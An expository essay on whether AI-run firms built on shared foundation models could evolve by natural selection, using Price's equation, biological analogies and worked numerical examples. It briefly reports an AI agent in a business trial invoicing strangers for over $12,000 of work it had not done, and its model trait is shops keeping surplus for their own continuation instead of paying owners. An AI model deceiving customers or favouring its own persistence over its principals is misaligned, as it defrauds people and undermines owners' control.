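# Shared foundation models and heritable variation among AI-run firms

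## What selection among firms would require

Natural selection can act on any population, living or not, whose members differ, leave unequal numbers of successors and pass their differences on. Business firms differ and compete, and many fail, but it is doubtful that they pass much on to later firms. Some writers have concluded that human companies hardly evolve at all.

In an AI-run firm, AI agents make the decisions, including most management decisions. AI agents are programs that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. Much of such a firm is software, which can be copied exactly, so a new firm could start as a duplicate of a successful one. But many AI-run firms would also depend on the same few AI models from the same few suppliers, and competition between nearly identical firms changes little, even if they can be copied exactly.

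### The AI-run firm as a stack

An AI-run firm might be an online shop that sells posters. Its agents pick the designs, set the prices, buy advertising, answer customers and deal with the printer. The agents run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that many firms adapt or call for their own uses. The shop pays the provider, the company that trained the model, for access. The firm's own layer is everything the shop adds to the model: its instructions, its memory of past dealings, its customer data, its tools, any retraining it has paid for, and the harness, the software that controls what information reaches the model, which tools the model can use and when it stops.

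The division is easy to see in *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulated business test from Andon Labs, a startup that puts AI models in charge of businesses. Every model receives the same instructions and the same tools for email, notes, reminders and moving stock, so only the model changes. The instructions are to act as an agent named Charles Paxton, who looks after one vending machine in San Francisco, pays $2 a day for the spot and will be judged only on the bank balance after a year. From a starting balance of $500, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The leaderboard gives margins of $1,074 and $2,094 for those averages because of run-to-run variation, meaning that the same model in the same harness does not end the year with the same balance each time.

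Real AI-run businesses had done much less well by late 2026. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists fifteen that AI models thought up and started themselves, all of which lost money, from $18 to $503 each. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each ran five of these businesses on one shared platform, with $1,000 per business. Astra ranked first despite making no sales, because it spent so little that it lost an average of only $89 per business. Fable made eleven of the twelve sales but lost an average of $203 per business. In the trial described in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models, each given $300 and a computer, earned nothing in 72 hours, and one invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had not done.

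Longer trials have had mixed results. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that a San Francisco shop run by an agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 has made sales but no profit. The agent had forgotten its own attendance policy until the humans at Andon Labs, who formally employ the staff, told it to search its memory. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that a Stockholm café run by a Gemini agent took in $5,700 in its first weeks and spent over $16,000, though some of that went on setup. The most favorable report concerns the vending business that Andon Labs installed in Anthropic's office. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that after six months it was doing so well that it had become a little boring. Petersson is not a neutral judge, and Anthropic described a small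 office vending business as a preliminary test. Self-supporting AI-run firms are still so rare that arguments about how they would evolve are mostly about firms that do not exist yet.

### Lewontin's conditions and heritability

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. Members of a population must vary in some trait, the variation must affect their fitness, and offspring must resemble their parents. A firm's fitness is how much it contributes to the next round of the population, by surviving or by leaving successors. Its offspring are successor firms, which a person or an agent sets up by copying all or part of an existing firm.

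Suppose some poster shops refund every complaint at once while others argue. If the shops that refund keep their customers and stay solvent longer, the policy affects fitness. If the founders of new shops also copy the policy of the shops that lasted, prompt refunds will spread. The process stops if any of these conditions is missing. For example, bankruptcies don't change the average policy if every shop already refunds at once, and a good policy doesn't spread beyond the shop that had it if founders always write their own from scratch.

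Heritability measures how fully the inheritance condition holds. It is the extent to which successors resemble their parents because they descend from them. One can picture it as the slope of a line that predicts a successor's trait from its parent's. A slope of 1 means that a difference between two parents reappears in full between their successors, and a slope of 0 means that it disappears. Resemblance that has other causes does not count. For example, a poster shop in Ohio and its successor in Ohio charge the same sales tax, but they would do so even if neither had ever copied the other.

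Heritability concerns differences, so it is narrower than the everyday idea of inheritance. Almost every child has two legs, like its parents, yet the heritability of leg number in humans is close to zero because most people with fewer than two lost a leg to an accident or disease. Among firms, heritable variation means differences that successors reproduce because they copied those firms. A trait that every firm shares therefore supplies no heritable variation, even if it passes down perfectly.

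Luck further complicates selection. The five businesses that Claude Fable 5.2 ran in the Andon Labs trial lost between $95 and $503. Part of that range presumably came from the business ideas, and part from who happened to click on an advertisement during three days in early December. A successor could copy only the ideas, so cloning the business that lost the least would mean selecting partly on luck.

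### Price's equation

In 1970, the American scientist George Price published an equation that expresses these conditions mathematically. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, picks it as the most important equation in evolutionary biology and gives its simplest form, in which the change in the average characteristic equals the covariance of relative fitness with the characteristic. The full version has one more term.

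Let z be a firm's value for some trait, such as its markup over cost. Let w be the number of firms it contributes to the next round, counting itself if it survives. Dividing w by the population's average gives relative fitness, v. Let Δz be the difference between the average trait of a firm's successors and the firm's own trait. Then the change in the population's average trait, Δz̄, is

Δz̄ = Cov(v, z) + E(v Δz)

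where Cov is the covariance and E the average over all the firms in the old round. The covariance is the part due to selection: it is positive if firms with more of the trait contribute more than their share to the next round. The second part is the transmission term. It records how successors, or the firms themselves, change apart from selection.

The derivation starts from the new average, which weights each old firm by its contribution to the next round and is therefore E(v(z + Δz)), or E(vz) + E(v Δz). Subtracting the old average, z̄, gives the change in the average. Because relative fitness averages 1 by construction, E(vz) − z̄ is the covariance of v and z, and E(v Δz) is the transmission term. The derivation assumes nothing about genes or markets. The equation is an identity that holds for any population in which each member of the new round can be traced to a member of the old, so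 it cannot be used for prediction without the fitnesses and the rule of inheritance.

Yudkowsky's example of a change in transmission is better nutrition, which makes people with the same genes taller. Among firms, a founder who rewrites the copied instructions would have an effect of this kind, and so would a provider that alters its model while the firms are running on it. (The covariance can also be split further, into a part between the customers of different providers and a part among the customers of each.)

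Imperfect heritability appears in the transmission term too. Say that successors keep only a fraction h of whatever made their parent unusual, and that nothing else shifts the trait. For each firm Δz is then −(1 − h)(z − z̄), the transmission term comes to −(1 − h) Cov(v, z), and the sum is

Δz̄ = h Cov(v, z)

Selection has its full effect on the population when copying is perfect and no effect when h is zero, however many firms go bankrupt. The loss also compounds with each generation, so if h is one half, only a sixteenth of what sets a firm apart remains after four.

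The covariance uses relative fitness, which matters for firms on shared models. Yudkowsky imagines a "Frodo gene" whose bearer saves the whole species from extinction. The gene does not spread as a result, because everyone benefits equally. Similarly, a better model that doubles every poster shop's sales may make all the shops richer, but it does not select among them, because none gains an edge over another.

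The equation also contains a covariance, where a reader might expect a correlation. Correlation measures how reliably one quantity goes with another, whatever the size of the differences. It is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. (Yudkowsky divides by the variance, which strictly gives the slope of a regression line, but his point stands.) One quantity can track another perfectly while varying only between 50.0001 and 50.0009. Covariance depends on the size of the differences, so it shrinks when they do.

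Imagine 300 poster shops in three equal groups, which copy themselves perfectly and differ only in their markup.

| Case | Markups of the three groups | Successors of each group | Correlation of markup with fitness | Change in average markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide range | 10%, 20%, 30% | 0, 100, 200 | 1 | 6.67 points |
| Narrow range, same market | 19.9%, 20%, 20.1% | 99, 100, 101 | 1 | 0.00067 points |
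| Narrow range, much harsher market | 19.9%, 20%, 20.1% | 0, 100, 200 | 1 | 0.067 points |

The markup predicts success perfectly in every row. In the second row the range is a hundred times narrower than in the first, and the response to selection is ten thousand times weaker. The response falls with the square of the range because the covariance here equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness on the trait. The harsher market in the last row restores part of the effect because its slope is a hundred times steeper, so that a tenth of a point separates extinction from doubling. Even so, the average moves by less than a tenth of a point, and without new variation further rounds could never carry it beyond 20.1%, the highest markup any shop started with.

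A narrow range of variation in a trait limits how far selection alone can move it. Selection within that range can still be strong or harmful, because even a small difference in the trait can matter a great deal if fitness depends on it steeply enough.

### Why human corporations evolve poorly

Yudkowsky disputed the popular idea that limited resources and competitors able to pass on characteristics are enough to guarantee evolution, by asking how much evolution would occur. Corporations compete, sometimes spin off new ones, and sometimes die. But much of a corporation's character comes from its key officers, and a chief executive cannot divide in two when the company founds a subsidiary. The subsidiary resembles its parent somewhat, and each later generation resembles that parent less. If great-great-grandchildren do not much resemble their great-great-grandparents, then whatever selection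 favoured more than four generations ago has been lost.

For comparison, he cites DNA, which copies itself with about one error per hundred million bases in each generation. By his figures, a gene with a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread, and a complex adaptation needs many such genes, each building on the last. Corporations are nowhere near this, partly because they copy themselves less faithfully and partly because they have had too few generations. Even if they had always copied themselves digitally, he estimates, they would be at most ten generations into their history. His requirements therefore include variation, faithful inheritance, and frequent turnover of a significant fraction of the population over many iterations.

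Yudkowsky attributes the complexity of corporations to human intelligence. He argues that people design a company's complicated features, and that whether the company goes bankrupt adds only a little information afterwards. Bankruptcy removes bad companies, so the ones we see are better than a random draw, but this filtering alone doesn't produce complicated features. Stars that burn out quickly are also rarer in the night sky, and later stars don't evolve a mechanism for burning longer as a result.

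Gwern Branwen similarly argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that corporations have variation and selection but no replication, because they consist of people. Large differences in efficiency between corporations persist for years. If the best corporations could clone themselves, their descendants should by now have taken over industry after industry, and then lost out to improved offspring of their own. This doesn't happen. A division that leaves a large company may lack whatever made the parent good, and an acquired company tends to keep its old character.

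"No replication" slightly overstates the case. Fast-food chains reproduce their outlets down to the menu and the kitchen layout. But a franchise copies well only what fits in a manual, which leaves out the judgement of the people at headquarters. Yudkowsky's version, that the resemblance is real but weak, seems more accurate, though it gives nearly the same result in the equation. Because h is small, even fierce competition produces little lasting change.

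Some objections that readers raised to Yudkowsky's post also apply to AI-run firms. One reader pointed out that other companies are likely to copy a company's successful idea, with no reproduction involved. Another doubted that this happens as readily as people think, and cited how few American manufacturers took up statistical quality control. A different objection was that, although building a complex adaptation may take hundreds of generations, a single round of selection can have dramatic results if a rare variant that copies itself without restraint already exists. That seems right, and it means that Yudkowsky's list describes what cumulative design requires, while a variant that already exists can take over under much weaker conditions.

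### Copying the whole firm

If people are what stops a corporation from replicating, a firm without people might replicate very well. Dwarkesh Patel, with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, makes this argument in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), which quotes Branwen's puzzle. Patel has in mind firms run by future AI systems that can do basically anything a human can, and he is 25% confident that the essay roughly describes them.

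Patel argues that a company with one excellent AI engineer can have a million of them, each with the same skills and tacit knowledge. A team that works well together can also be copied, along with its working relationships, so a firm can duplicate whichever combination of workers has proved most effective. Management is software too, so copies of the same AI chief executive could replace thousands of middle managers. Everything essential to the firm could then be copied. Investors cannot start a hundred companies with a hundred Elon Musks, but they could do so with an AI equivalent and use the most successful company as the template for the next. Patel considers this capacity to evolve the most profound difference between AI firms and human ones.

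To reproduce the poster shop, someone would only need to copy its instructions, memory, tools and harness into a new account and connect them to the same model. The second shop would have the first one's habits, and h in the equation would rise from near zero to near one.

This deals with the weak resemblance between parent and offspring, but less completely with Yudkowsky's complaint about the number of generations. Founding a digital shop may take minutes, but judging it takes as long as customers take to decide, and judging it too early can reward the wrong thing. In the 77-hour Andon Labs trial, the winning model was the one that sold nothing. Branwen observes that bankruptcy gives a company one bit of feedback on what may be billions of decisions, and faster copying does not add to that feedback. Patel himself raises the possibility that a firm able to copy any talent it needs would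 have no reason to buy from other firms and would grow until it absorbed them, leaving no population of firms to select among. He thinks that outcome is not inevitable, because a company's internal planning would still need the market's profits and losses to keep it realistic.

The harder problem is variation. Patel's main examples are Google and Tesla, which train their own models, and he expects a firm's advantage to lie in knowledge and data that rivals cannot get. The poster shop rents its model from a provider that may supply the same one to a thousand competing poster shops. All of them would then share whatever the model contributes to how they negotiate, write and judge risk. Every successor would inherit that contribution intact, but it would add nothing to the covariance, because no shop has more of it than another. Yudkowsky's nanodevices are an extreme case, since they would copy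 themselves perfectly and therefore hardly evolve.

Digital copying thus raises h, but a common model narrows the spread of z, and the response to selection depends on both. The shops can still differ in their instructions, memory, data and tools, and some may rent a model from another provider. The more those differences affect which shops survive, the more selection could change the population.

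## Inherited from a parent firm or bought from a supplier

Two poster shops may both refund every complaint immediately because the founder of one copied the other's instructions, or because both rent a model that tends to refund unless its instructions forbid it. Customers would notice no difference between the two cases. But selection among the shops can spread a copied policy, whereas a habit that comes with the model is already in every shop that rents it.

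Here a trait counts as inherited if a successor has it because its parent firm had it, and as supplied if both firms got it from the same outside source. Biologists need a similar distinction. Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) quotes a definition by John Endler that requires a relationship between parents and offspring "at least partially independent of common environmental effects". Godfrey-Smith adds that the requirement is comparative, so parent and offspring need only be more alike than randomly chosen members of different generations. If all the poster shops rent the same model, the model makes a shop no more like its own successor than like another shop's.

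A trait is inherited from the parent firm, rather than bought from a supplier, if the successor would have differed in it had the parent differed and everything outside the parent stayed the same. But selection can act on an inherited trait only if firms differ in it.

### Four parts of a poster shop

A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine its output. Most shops never hold them, because their agents send each request to the provider's computers. If a fault connected the parent shop to a slightly different version of the model, the successor would still open its own account and get the standard version, so the difference would end with the parent. The weights therefore fail the test when each successor gets access to the model from the provider. They would pass if the parent kept the weights in a file on its own machines and the founder copied that file, as could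 happen if the firm had retrained the model.

A firm's choice of model provider is recorded in a settings file and a contract. If the founder of a successor firm copies both from the parent, the successor inherits the choice, because it would have had a different provider if the parent had. If the founder instead rents whichever model tops a leaderboard, the choice is not inherited, because the successor would have got the same model regardless of which one the parent used.

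This makes it harder to say whether the model's habits are inherited. If the parent had argued with customers because it rented from another provider, a successor that copied the contract would argue too, but not if the cause had been a fault in the parent's own connection. Applying the test therefore requires specifying what caused the imagined difference. Firms can inherit a supplied model's habits, but only all together, by inheriting the choice of provider.

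With three providers, the choice of provider is an inherited trait with three variants. Selection on it can be effective, but not for long. If a tenth of the shops used one provider and left 10% more successors per round than the others, that provider would have about half of the shops after 23 rounds and 99% after 72. There would then be almost no variation left to select from until a provider released something new. Picking one of three options also carries at most 1.6 bits of information, while Yudkowsky reckons that the complex features of a corporation take hundreds of bits to specify. Firms that use different models for different jobs can vary more. A shop with separate agents for designs, prices, advertising, customers and the printer could combine three providers in 243 ways.

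Each variant is a package of traits, some of which will spread without helping anyone. If one provider's model negotiates well and its customers prosper, its writing style will also become more common, even if buyers do not care about style. Godfrey-Smith calls this a correlated response and does not count it as natural selection on the accompanying trait, because that trait did not contribute to the success.

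A founder who copies a parent firm's instruction and memory files passes on every peculiarity in the text, including mistakes. If the parent's notes wrongly list the printer as closed on Thursdays, the successor's notes will too. But a founder who asks the model to write new instructions for each shop will get similar instructions each time, and that similarity comes from the model. A template that the provider gives to all its customers also makes firms similar without any inheritance from a parent.

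Customers and licences are harder to pass on. A licence to trade usually belongs to a particular legal person, so a successor must apply for its own whether or not its parent held one. A customer list is easy to copy, but copying it creates no new customers, so ten clones of a shop with 1,000 loyal customers would compete with the original for the same 1,000 people. A parent can instead hand half of its customers to its successor. The successor's trade then does depend on the parent's, but the parent loses the customers that the successor gains.

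### Devices built from a master copy

The devices in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* are hypothetical molecular machines that build copies of themselves. Yudkowsky discusses a proposal from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, to encrypt the devices' building instructions so that changing a single bit scrambles the whole set. A device with a slightly defective robot arm would still give its offspring a digital copy of the original instructions. The offspring would then build a normal arm, so the assembly error would not be inherited.

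The instructions are inherited, because each device gets them from its parent. But the encryption turns any altered version into nonsense, so there are no working variants to pass on. Rented weights lead to much the same result for a different reason. Each shop gets them directly from the provider, so the weights have no line of descent among the shops.

Yudkowsky allows one exception, which he calls a prion, after the misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A device's arm might fail to grab a carbon atom that belongs in the offspring's arm. The offspring's arm would then fail in the same way, and the defect would pass to later generations with the instructions unchanged. He expects the effect on reproduction to be tiny. In his example, the altered device copies itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000, an advantage of one part in a hundred million.

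AI-run firms could have something similar to prions. An agent might read a wrong note in its shop's memory, believe it, and repeat it in the files it prepares for a successor. A false note about what customers will pay could easily change a shop's profits by several per cent, so Yudkowsky's reason for disregarding prions does not apply to firms.

### Seed that growers buy every year

Growers of hybrid maize buy new seed each season because plants grown from a hybrid crop's grain do not reliably keep its traits. This year's plants do not descend from last year's, so a plant that resisted disease contributes nothing to the next crop. The variation that breeders can select from is in the seed companies' parent lines. A farm can still choose the same seed again, much as a shop can keep the same provider.

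In 1970 that choice gave American farmers little protection. Seed companies had come to rely on maize with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and a maize plant gets it from the parent that bears the seed. Plants with the Texas type produced no working pollen, so the companies didn't have to remove tassels by hand to control which plants fertilised which. An estimated 85 to 90% of the maize grown in the United States in 1970 had this cytoplasm, which also made plants extremely vulnerable to a new race of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, puts the loss at 15% of the crop, worth $1.0 billion then and at least $6 billion in 2015. Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024), in *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, put it at about 16%, or some $8 billion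 in current terms.

Shortly before, plant pathologists in Wisconsin had in effect run the counterfactual test in the field. They had noticed another disease, yellow leaf blight, badly affecting the female plants in crossing fields but hardly touching the males. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025), they then planted inbred lines that were genetically identical except that one had the Texas cytoplasm. Only the plants with the Texas cytoplasm were susceptible. Don Duvick, chief corn breeder at the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred, said in MPR's radio report *Crop seeds, part 1* (1984) that breeders had not known the Texas cytoplasm made corn susceptible to southern corn leaf blight.

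Most of the hybrids were thus the same variant in the respect that mattered in 1970, even though their other genes differed. Three model providers may likewise count as fewer than three variants if their models share a weakness.

The remedy also came from the suppliers. The epidemic lasted only a year. Seed companies went back to normal cytoplasm and growers planted what the companies sold; resistant plants did not take over the fields by leaving more seed. Balint-Kurti and Pataky regard the epidemic as an unlucky result of a useful technique, rather than the grievous error by breeders that it is usually called. That seems fair to the breeders, but it makes the precedent more worrying, because it means a dangerous shared weakness can arise without anyone being careless.

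### Microbes that hosts pick up

Animals and plants depend on microbes for many functions, and some biologists treat a host and its microbes, together called a holobiont, as a single unit of selection. Moran and Sloan (2015) are sceptical of this view in *The Hologenome Concept*. Closely related hosts often have similar microbes, but this may be because host lineages hand them down or because similar hosts admit similar microbes from their surroundings. Showerheads, for example, have a characteristic set of water bacteria without inheriting them.

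Aphids pass the bacterium *Buchnera*, which provides them with nutrients, from mother to offspring. Moran and Sloan accept that selection has acted on aphid and bacterium together. A young bobtail squid instead picks up its luminous bacteria from the seawater, so its mother's strain makes no direct difference. Moran and Sloan write that most associations between microbes and animals or plants are not heritable. Hurst (2017), in *Extended genomes*, also treats direct passage from parent to offspring as a key factor in whether the holobiont is a useful level of selection. Supporters of the idea concede in *The holobiont as a unit of selection* that a holobiont that acquires its microbes from outside its parents is not a unit of selection in the sense of something that reproduces. The dispute continues in the 2026 review *The hologenome concept and its implications for animal breeding*.

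Roughgarden (2020), in *Holobiont Evolution*, questions whether evolution needs inheritance from one's own parents. In one version of Roughgarden's mathematical model, young hosts receive their parents' microbes, apart from a small fraction that all hosts exchange. In the other, which Roughgarden calls collective inheritance, they draw on a pool that combines the microbes of all the parents. Selection on hosts changes the population in both versions.

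Suppose that half the hosts carry a helpful strain and, because they thrive, put twice as many microbes into the pool as the others. The helpful strain then makes up two thirds of the pool and, on average, two thirds of the microbes in every young host, whoever its parents were. Young hosts resemble their own parents no more than they resemble other adults, yet the strain's average share has risen from a half to two thirds. The counterfactual test detects inheritance from a particular parent, so failing it does not rule out every kind of evolution.

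A provider would create a pool of this kind if it trained its next model on customers' records and thriving shops supplied more of those records. What the thriving shops had learned would then reach their rivals too. Unlike young hosts, which each draw their own sample of microbes, the shops would all receive the same model, so none would gain an advantage over the others from it.

Some cases fall in between. *What is the hologenome concept of evolution?* (Morris, 2018) describes the idea that social animals such as whales enrich the surrounding water with their own lineage's bacteria, which their young then pick up. If a mother's bacteria had been different, her calf's would have been somewhat different too. Likewise, if ten shops contribute equally to shared notes and a successor reads all of them, about a tenth of what the successor inherits comes from each shop.

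### Success that depends on circumstances

Godfrey-Smith also debated the partnership between acacia trees and ants with Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), who reviewed his book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. Some acacias grow hollow structures that house ants, and the ants guard the tree. The philosopher Kim Sterelny regards the tree and its ants as a single adapted unit. Godfrey-Smith replies that the pair does not reproduce as a unit. Trees and ant colonies reproduce separately, and the ants in a young tree would descend from those in its parent only by accident. He therefore explains the partnership as the evolution of two populations, each part of the other's environment. If the ants began to seek out their own tree's seedlings and settle an offshoot of the colony there, the pair would be starting to reproduce as a unit.

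A poster shop that rents its model is like the acacia, because the shop descends from other shops while the model descends from the provider's earlier models.

A shop that can be copied only with the provider's computers may still reproduce. *A pluralistic view of holobionts in the context of process ontology* uses the term scaffolded reproducer for anything whose reproduction depends on other reproducers, such as a virus in a cell. The biologist David Queller, another of the book's reviewers, sees no serious obstacle in such dependence. Cowbirds evolve even though they lay their eggs in other species' nests and leave the hosts to raise the young.

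Godfrey-Smith also asks how far differences in reproduction come from intrinsic differences between individuals, meaning differences in properties that do not depend on the existence and arrangement of other objects. He labels this quantity S and argues that it is high in the clearest cases of natural selection. His example of low S is two individuals who are much alike internally, but lightning kills one and the other leaves many children. The philosopher Daniel Dennett observes in his review that selection is as good as random when S is very low. A poster shop that prospers because it holds the only licence at a railway station is an example of low S, because a clone elsewhere would inherit its instructions but not its sales.

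It is less clear whether a rented model counts as intrinsic to the shop. Sterelny suggests there could be a bird species in which neither sex has the whole courtship display, because each bird knows only how to respond to its partner's last move. Godfrey-Smith accepts that the male's ability to perform his side would then not be intrinsic, and treats the display as the joint product of two evolved traits. A shop's instructions are also a set of responses, and they produce behaviour only when a model reads them. The instructions belong to the shop, but much of the skill in carrying them out comes from the rented model. Selection can improve the instructions if they are the reason some shops do better, but if the reason is the model, selection favours the choice of a particular provider.

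### Inheritance imposed from outside

Successors may inherit more if someone outside the firms arranges it. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that external structures can impose heritable variation on a higher level of organisation, an idea known as ecological scaffolding. In Rainey's example, bacteria in a pond form mats around reeds, and the gaps between the reeds keep the mats separate. When one mat collapses, cells from another can colonise the empty reed, and the new mat resembles the one they came from. The layout of the pond lets the mats reproduce even though they have evolved no means of doing so themselves.

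Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell ran an experiment on the same principle. They filled 60 wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria that were genetically identical except for a colour marker. Every 48 hours they discarded half the communities and started two new ones from each of the rest, using a sample of about 100 cells for each. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green cells had taken over every community after 35 rounds, but both colours persisted when they kept the communities closest to an even mix. Selection worked even though the two kinds of cell initially had no interaction that would make a new community resemble its parent, which left resemblance to the luck of the sample.

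Rainey's argument is compatible with Godfrey-Smith's, though Rainey does not present it as a reply. Godfrey-Smith asks why some individuals do better than others. In the experiment, those differences depended on each community's own mix of colours. The wells and the transfers came from outside, but they affected every community alike.

Rainey also predicts that people and their AI devices could become joint units of selection if a rule required parents to copy the contents of their devices onto their children's. This already happens to some extent, since even a child with a new device is likely to receive the parents' apps and subscriptions. The child inherits the subscriptions, as a poster shop inherits its contract with its provider, although the device itself comes from a supplier.

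An investor could impose such a rule on AI-run firms by closing the worst half of a portfolio every quarter and duplicating each remaining firm, with the same contract, model version and files. The choice of provider would then pass to successors as reliably as the instructions. But the rule would not create differences between providers. If Rogers and McConnell had filled every well with only green cells, selecting for an even mix would not have brought back the red ones. Similarly, if every firm in the portfolio starts with the same model, the investor can select only among the firms' own layers.

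## Dividing the variation between providers and firms: a worked example

How much an investor loses by selecting only among firms' own layers depends on whether the differences in the wider market are mostly between customers of different providers or among customers of the same provider. One version of Price's equation measures these two kinds of difference separately.

### The equation with firms grouped by provider

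George Price published the grouped version in 1972. The philosopher Samir Okasha explains its terms in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis* (2004), and treats the subject at book length in *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006). With firms grouped by provider, and with the transmission term included, the change in the average trait is

Δz̄ = Cov(V, Z) + E[Cov(v, z) among each provider's customers] + E(v Δz)

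As before, z and v are a firm's trait and relative fitness, and Z and V are their averages among one provider's customers.

The covariance of V and Z is selection between providers' customer groups. It is positive if providers whose customers have more of the trait also have customers that leave more successors. The middle term is selection within the groups, calculated by finding the covariance of fitness and trait among each provider's customers and averaging the results across providers. Both calculations weight each provider by its number of customers. The transmission term is the same as in the ungrouped equation.

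The covariance splits this way because a firm's difference from the market average equals its difference from its provider's average plus the provider average's difference from the market average. Fitness divides the same way. Multiplying the two sums gives mixed products, which cancel when added across each provider's firms because those firms' differences from their provider's average add up to zero.

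As before, each covariance is a variance multiplied by the slope of fitness on the trait. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, therefore treats the share of the variance between groups as the weight of selection between groups. If the slope is the same at both levels, a market with 80% of its variance between providers also has 80% of its selection between providers.

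### One round among 1,000 shops

Suppose 1,000 poster shops rent their models from three providers. The trait is the share of its surplus that a shop keeps for its own continuation instead of paying to its owner. A shop that keeps more can survive a bad month and has more to spend on setting up successors. All the numbers here are invented.

Shops on provider A's model keep 0.20 of their surplus on average, shops on B's keep 0.30 and shops on C's keep 0.50. Half the shops on each model keep 0.05 more than that model's average and half keep 0.05 less, because their own layers differ. A shop's fitness is 1 + 2(z − 0.30), where z is the share of its surplus that it keeps.

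| Provider | Shops | Share kept (lower half, upper half) | Fitness (lower half, upper half) | Successors (lower half, upper half) | Shops in next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.15, 0.25 | 0.7, 0.9 | 140, 180 | 320 |
| B | 400 | 0.25, 0.35 | 0.9, 1.1 | 180, 220 | 400 |
| C | 200 | 0.45, 0.55 | 1.3, 1.5 | 130, 150 | 280 |

The market average is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.30. Average fitness is therefore 1, the number of shops stays at 1,000, and fitness equals relative fitness.

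The variance between providers is 0.4 × (0.10)² + 0.4 × 0² + 0.2 × (0.20)² = 0.012. The variance among each provider's customers is (0.05)² = 0.0025. Differences between providers thus make up 83% of the total variance of 0.0145. The slope is 2 at both levels, so selection contributes 0.024 between providers and 0.005 within them. If every successor were a perfect copy, the average would rise from 0.30 to 0.329.

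The two kinds of selection can also oppose each other. Suppose that owners compare shops that use the same model and close those that pay out least, so that keeping more is a disadvantage among a provider's customers. With perfect copying, the slope within providers would then have to be −9.6 to cancel the gain of 0.024 between providers. It would have to be nearly five times as steep as the slope of 2 between providers because the variance within them is so small.

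### What the successors keep

Successors are rarely perfect copies. Suppose they use the same provider as their parent but inherit only 40% of the parent's deviation from that provider's average. The successors of a B shop that kept 0.35 would keep 0.32. The transmission term is −0.6 × 0.005 = −0.003, so the average rises by 0.026 instead of 0.029.

Successor shops copy their parents' contract faithfully but lose more than half of everything else. This loss is easy to overlook in figures for the whole market, because plotting successors against parents across all 1,000 shops gives a slope of 0.013/0.0145, or about 0.90, which could be mistaken for faithful copying of all the parents' ways.

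The result depends heavily on how successors come by their provider.

| Case (successors keep 40% of their parent's own deviation) | Selection between providers | Selection within providers | Transmission term | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successors keep their parent's provider | 0.024 | 0.005 | −0.003 | 0.026 |
| All shops use provider B | 0 | 0.005 | −0.003 | 0.002 |
| Successors choose providers in the old proportions, whatever their parent used | 0.024 | 0.005 | −0.027 | 0.002 |
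| All successors choose provider C | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.173 | 0.202 |

With a single provider, the gain falls by more than nine tenths.

If successors choose a provider from the market regardless of which one their parent used, C's customers still leave more successors than A's, so selection between providers is still 0.024. But 40% of all successors choose A, 40% choose B and 20% choose C, the same shares as before the round. The transmission term exactly cancels this 0.024 gain, and the average again rises by only 0.002.

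That cancellation requires founders to ignore success as well as parentage. If they choose providers in the proportions found after the round, 32% for A, 40% for B and 28% for C, the gain of 0.024 remains even though no successor's choice depends on its own parent. Roughgarden's hosts inherit collectively in the same way. If every founder rents the model at the top of a leaderboard, and that model is C's, the average rises by 0.202. Most of this change is in the transmission term, because it comes from founders changing provider and not from some shops outliving others.

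Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated a market in which users do take success into account. Each of 512 users had an assistant built on one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to be either collective or selfish. The assistants played games in which individual and common interests conflict. Each user then looked at a random peer, and the better the peer had done, the more likely the user was to copy the peer's model and attitude together. Users could not copy the exact strategy that a peer's assistant followed, since users seldom know it. Copying therefore passed on the choice of provider but only a small part of the user's own layer, the collective or selfish attitude. With larger groups of players, selfish assistants came to dominate and everyone's returns were low.

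The figure of 0.002 for a single provider follows from the numbers chosen for the example, and real selection among own layers can be far stronger. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which twenty agents answered arithmetic problems for pay. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents. When wrong answers cost money, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in 25 rounds, or 2.3 percentage points a round, about the same as the gain between providers in the example. When each unit of output text cost money instead, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%.

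Selection may not explain all of the rise. The same model rewrote the instructions, and it might tend to make them more elaborate, an effect that would belong in the transmission term. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore ran a version in which they removed agents at random. Accuracy in that version rose from 38% to 67%, a change that was not statistically significant over ten runs but is large enough to matter if real. The fall to 10% is clearer evidence of selection, because selection had to work against any such tendency.

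They chose a task on which instructions were likely to matter a great deal, because models multiply large numbers much better when they write out the steps. The variance among agents on one model was therefore large. For a trait that instructions hardly affect, 0.002 might be too high.

### The ceiling on selection among a few models

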